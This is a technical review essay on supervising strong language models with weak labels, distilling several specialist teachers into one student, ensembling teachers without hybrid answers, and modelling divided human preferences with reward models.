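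They treat the strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas. The model can already produce the desired behaviour, and training only has to change how often each concept appears. The weak examples are imperfect evidence of which concept the developer wants. If the model assigns 90% probability to the right concept after seeing them, about 10% of its refined answers still come from the wrong one, and refining answers to more questions doesn't reduce that share. If the student instead trains directly on the weak labels, it copies the supervisors' errors as well as the intended concept. Under the paper's assumptions, neither method is statistically consistent.

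A third method estimates the concepts from the strong model's own outputs and, separately, from the weak labels. It then matches the two sets and keeps the strong model's version of the concept that matches the weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues tried this by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona, using weak labels from four small models. They grouped the strong model's own answers into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster closest to the weak labels. Direct training on the weak labels lowered accuracy, while refinement kept accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The clustering method did well on both accuracy and persona, but the researchers call it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where the concepts are not two clearly different styles.

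Adding supervisors would not remove a bias they all share. *Trust Functions* (2026) avoids the expense of several teachers by estimating, before training, when a single weak teacher can be trusted.

### Distilling several specialists into one model

Developers also use several teachers that are each better than the student at something. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and NVIDIA, describe combining specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and a teacher supplies probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. The older, offline version trains the student on fixed text.

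If all the teachers score the same text, the earlier results on merged targets apply at every token. With forward KL, separate losses are equivalent to one loss on the teachers' arithmetic mean, as *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) proves for a student that learns from answers to several versions of a prompt. On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, for which the equivalent teacher is the geometric mean. The separate and merged losses differ by a term that measures how much the teachers disagree after a given beginning. This term is constant for fixed text, but a student training on its own text could also lower it by producing more beginnings on which the teachers agree. The standard update omits this effect because it treats the text before each token as fixed.

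The geometric mean dilutes skills that only one teacher has. Suppose the mathematics teacher multiplies the odds of the right token by 20 relative to the model all the teachers started from, and two other teachers leave the odds unchanged. The geometric mean of the three multiplies the odds by only 2.7, the cube root of 20.

In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this dilution lowers the student's score. They distilled specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following into a model with 3 billion parameters. Before distillation, the student averaged 24.9 across the three domains, while the specialists, each tested in its own domain, averaged 30.5. The student reached 28.0 when trained with separate losses of equal weight, and 30.2 when trained using only the teacher that matched each prompt's domain label.

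Their own method needs no domain labels. At each token, it measures how far each teacher's predictions have moved from the shared starting model, divides by that teacher's typical movement, and gives most of the weight to the teacher with the largest result. It scored 30.0, and on prompts that mixed two skills, where no single domain label fits, it scored 30.4, compared with 27.7 for equal weights. For any given weights, the objective still equals one loss on a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' predictions, so the improvement comes from the weights and not from separating the losses. *X-Token* (2026) reports that fixed weights worked better than weights based on the teachers' confidence. Its teachers can split text into different tokens, so their probabilities cannot simply be averaged. This is a practical reason to keep a separate loss for each teacher.

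### Do the teachers conflict?

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found little conflict between three similar specialist teachers. The highest and lowest probabilities they assigned to the student's token differed by more than a factor of 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Even so, replacing the matching teacher with the average of all three teachers' log-probabilities on all other tokens lowered the student's score by 0.83 points. Small differences between teachers evidently account for much of a specialist's skill.

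The larger problem was unequal weighting. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the prompts but supplied about 1% of the training tokens, because their answers averaged 409 tokens and the others about 10,500. Photographs with different numbers of labels cause the same problem. Giving each domain an equal share of the token weight added 1.17 points. With two further corrections, the score rose from 28.05 to 31.24, close to the 31.55 of three separate students with one teacher each. Merging the specialists' parameters without distillation scored 30.46 when their changes to the starting model were added together, and 27.87 with a plain average.

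Other researchers do see conflict between teachers. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) argues that using one teacher per domain produces clashing updates to the student's shared parameters, which can happen even if the teachers agree on most tokens. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that uses every teacher to set each token's reward. The reward is +1 if all the teachers give the token a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if they all give it a lower one. If they differ, the matching teacher determines the reward, unless another teacher strongly disagrees, in which case the reward is 0. The reward depends on the student's current prediction, so no fixed merged teacher could supply it.

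This student solved 32.9% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, while a student with one teacher per prompt solved 27.9%. Scores on most other benchmarks rose by one to two points. Preventing conflict between domains probably doesn't explain all of the programming gain, because a student that learned from the code teacher alone also scored 27.9%, though on a different mix of problems.

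Whether the student trains on fixed text or on its own text can matter more than how the teachers are combined. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned agent tasks from teachers with 8 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning on fixed text recovered 99.3% of the teachers' ability on those tasks but lowered performance on other tasks by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation, which trains on the student's own text, recovered 73.3% and lowered performance on other tasks by 3.3 points. With teachers the same size as the student, both methods recovered more than 94%.

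### Answers that no teacher would give

Even when several language models agree on every token, the full text may not make sense. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes the usual way to combine language models, which is to average their next-token probabilities, draw a token, and repeat.

Suppose one teacher would answer a traveller "10:15, platform 2" and another "11:40, platform 5". The averaged teacher gives each time a probability of one half. Each original teacher may still predict its own platform after the other's time, and the average then gives each platform a probability of one half too. Half of all answers then pair one teacher's time with the other's platform, sending the traveller to the wrong platform.

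Averaging whole answers avoids this. It gives each complete answer a probability of one half, which amounts to updating the teachers' weights as the text grows:

weight of teacher k ∝ w_k · (probability that teacher k would have written the text so far)

After "10:15", the second teacher's weight drops to zero and platform 2 is certain. A student learns this mixture if it trains on complete answers from each teacher, with a separate cross-entropy loss for each teacher. The equality between separate losses and a merged target doesn't apply here, because each teacher's loss is computed on different text and therefore on different predictions. Joint decoding also avoids hybrids, since it picks one teacher's complete answer.

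Merging teachers token by token is safer when there is one correct sequence and the teachers reproduce it imperfectly. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) studies this case. An ensemble writes one chain of reasoning for each new prompt, and a student trains on those chains. The student's chance of departing from the correct chain is at most five times the ensemble's error, plus a term that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The guarantee requires each prompt to have a single correct chain, so it does not cover the two travel answers.

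### People who prefer different answers

Human teachers of language models mostly compare answers instead of writing them. The standard preference loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a reward model gives each answer a score r and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training minimises cross-entropy against people's choices. Since that loss is linear in the target, training on everyone's pooled choices is the same as training on the share of people who chose A. The reward model learns only that share, not which people chose A.

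Suppose 60% of people value A at 2 points more than B, and 40% value B at 5 points more than A. Under the logistic model of choice, people in the first group choose A 88% of the time and people in the second group less than 1% of the time. A wins 53% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A slightly higher, by 0.12. A population in which everyone barely prefers A would produce the same score. Yet B is worth 0.8 points more than A to people on average. The logistic curve causes this error because even a very strong preference can only make a choice nearly certain.

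*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that, even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model fitted to pooled preferences ranks answers by how often each beats the alternatives (the Borda rule) rather than by average value. The paper suggests recording how long people take to choose, because stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, combines people's preferences in the same way as the pooled reward model.

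### Separate models for groups and individuals

Siththaranjan and colleagues called unrecorded differences of this kind "hidden context" in 2023. *MiCRo* (2025) cites them and Chakraborty and colleagues for the finding that a single reward function systematically underfits a divided population. It proposes a mixture of reward models, one per group, with weights that depend on the prompt. The predicted share for A is then a weighted average of the groups' probabilities.

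Finding the groups is difficult if the comparisons are anonymous. A mixture with groups at +2 and −5 predicts the same 53% as a single group at +0.12, so both fit the data equally well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that two-way comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Unlike a pooled share, a ranking shows which preferences occur together in one person.

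Training a model for each person avoids guessing about groups but needs far more data. A pooled estimate of how often people prefer one style of answer to another takes about 100 comparisons to reach a standard error of 5 percentage points. Separate estimates for 1,000 people take about 100 comparisons each, or 100,000 in total. With ten comparisons per person, each person's estimate has a standard error of about 16 points. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that when preferences differ, one user's comparisons need not help with learning another user's preferences.

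Data from other people help if people differ in only a few respects. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that everyone's reward depends on the same features of an answer, such as length or formality, and that only the weights on those features vary. One shared model infers a new person's weights from a few of their comparisons. It learns to make this inference from many people's data, so each new person has to supply much less. If a person cares about something outside the shared features, the model will still misjudge their preferences, however many comparisons they make.

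Separate reward models also don't settle which answer to give when everyone must receive the same one. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF (2024) trains the language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group. In the example, the second group loses 5 points under A and the first group loses 2 under B, so protecting whichever group loses most means choosing B. The choice would still be B if the second group were 1% of users. Comparing the groups' losses also requires a common scale for their scores, which preference data do not provide.
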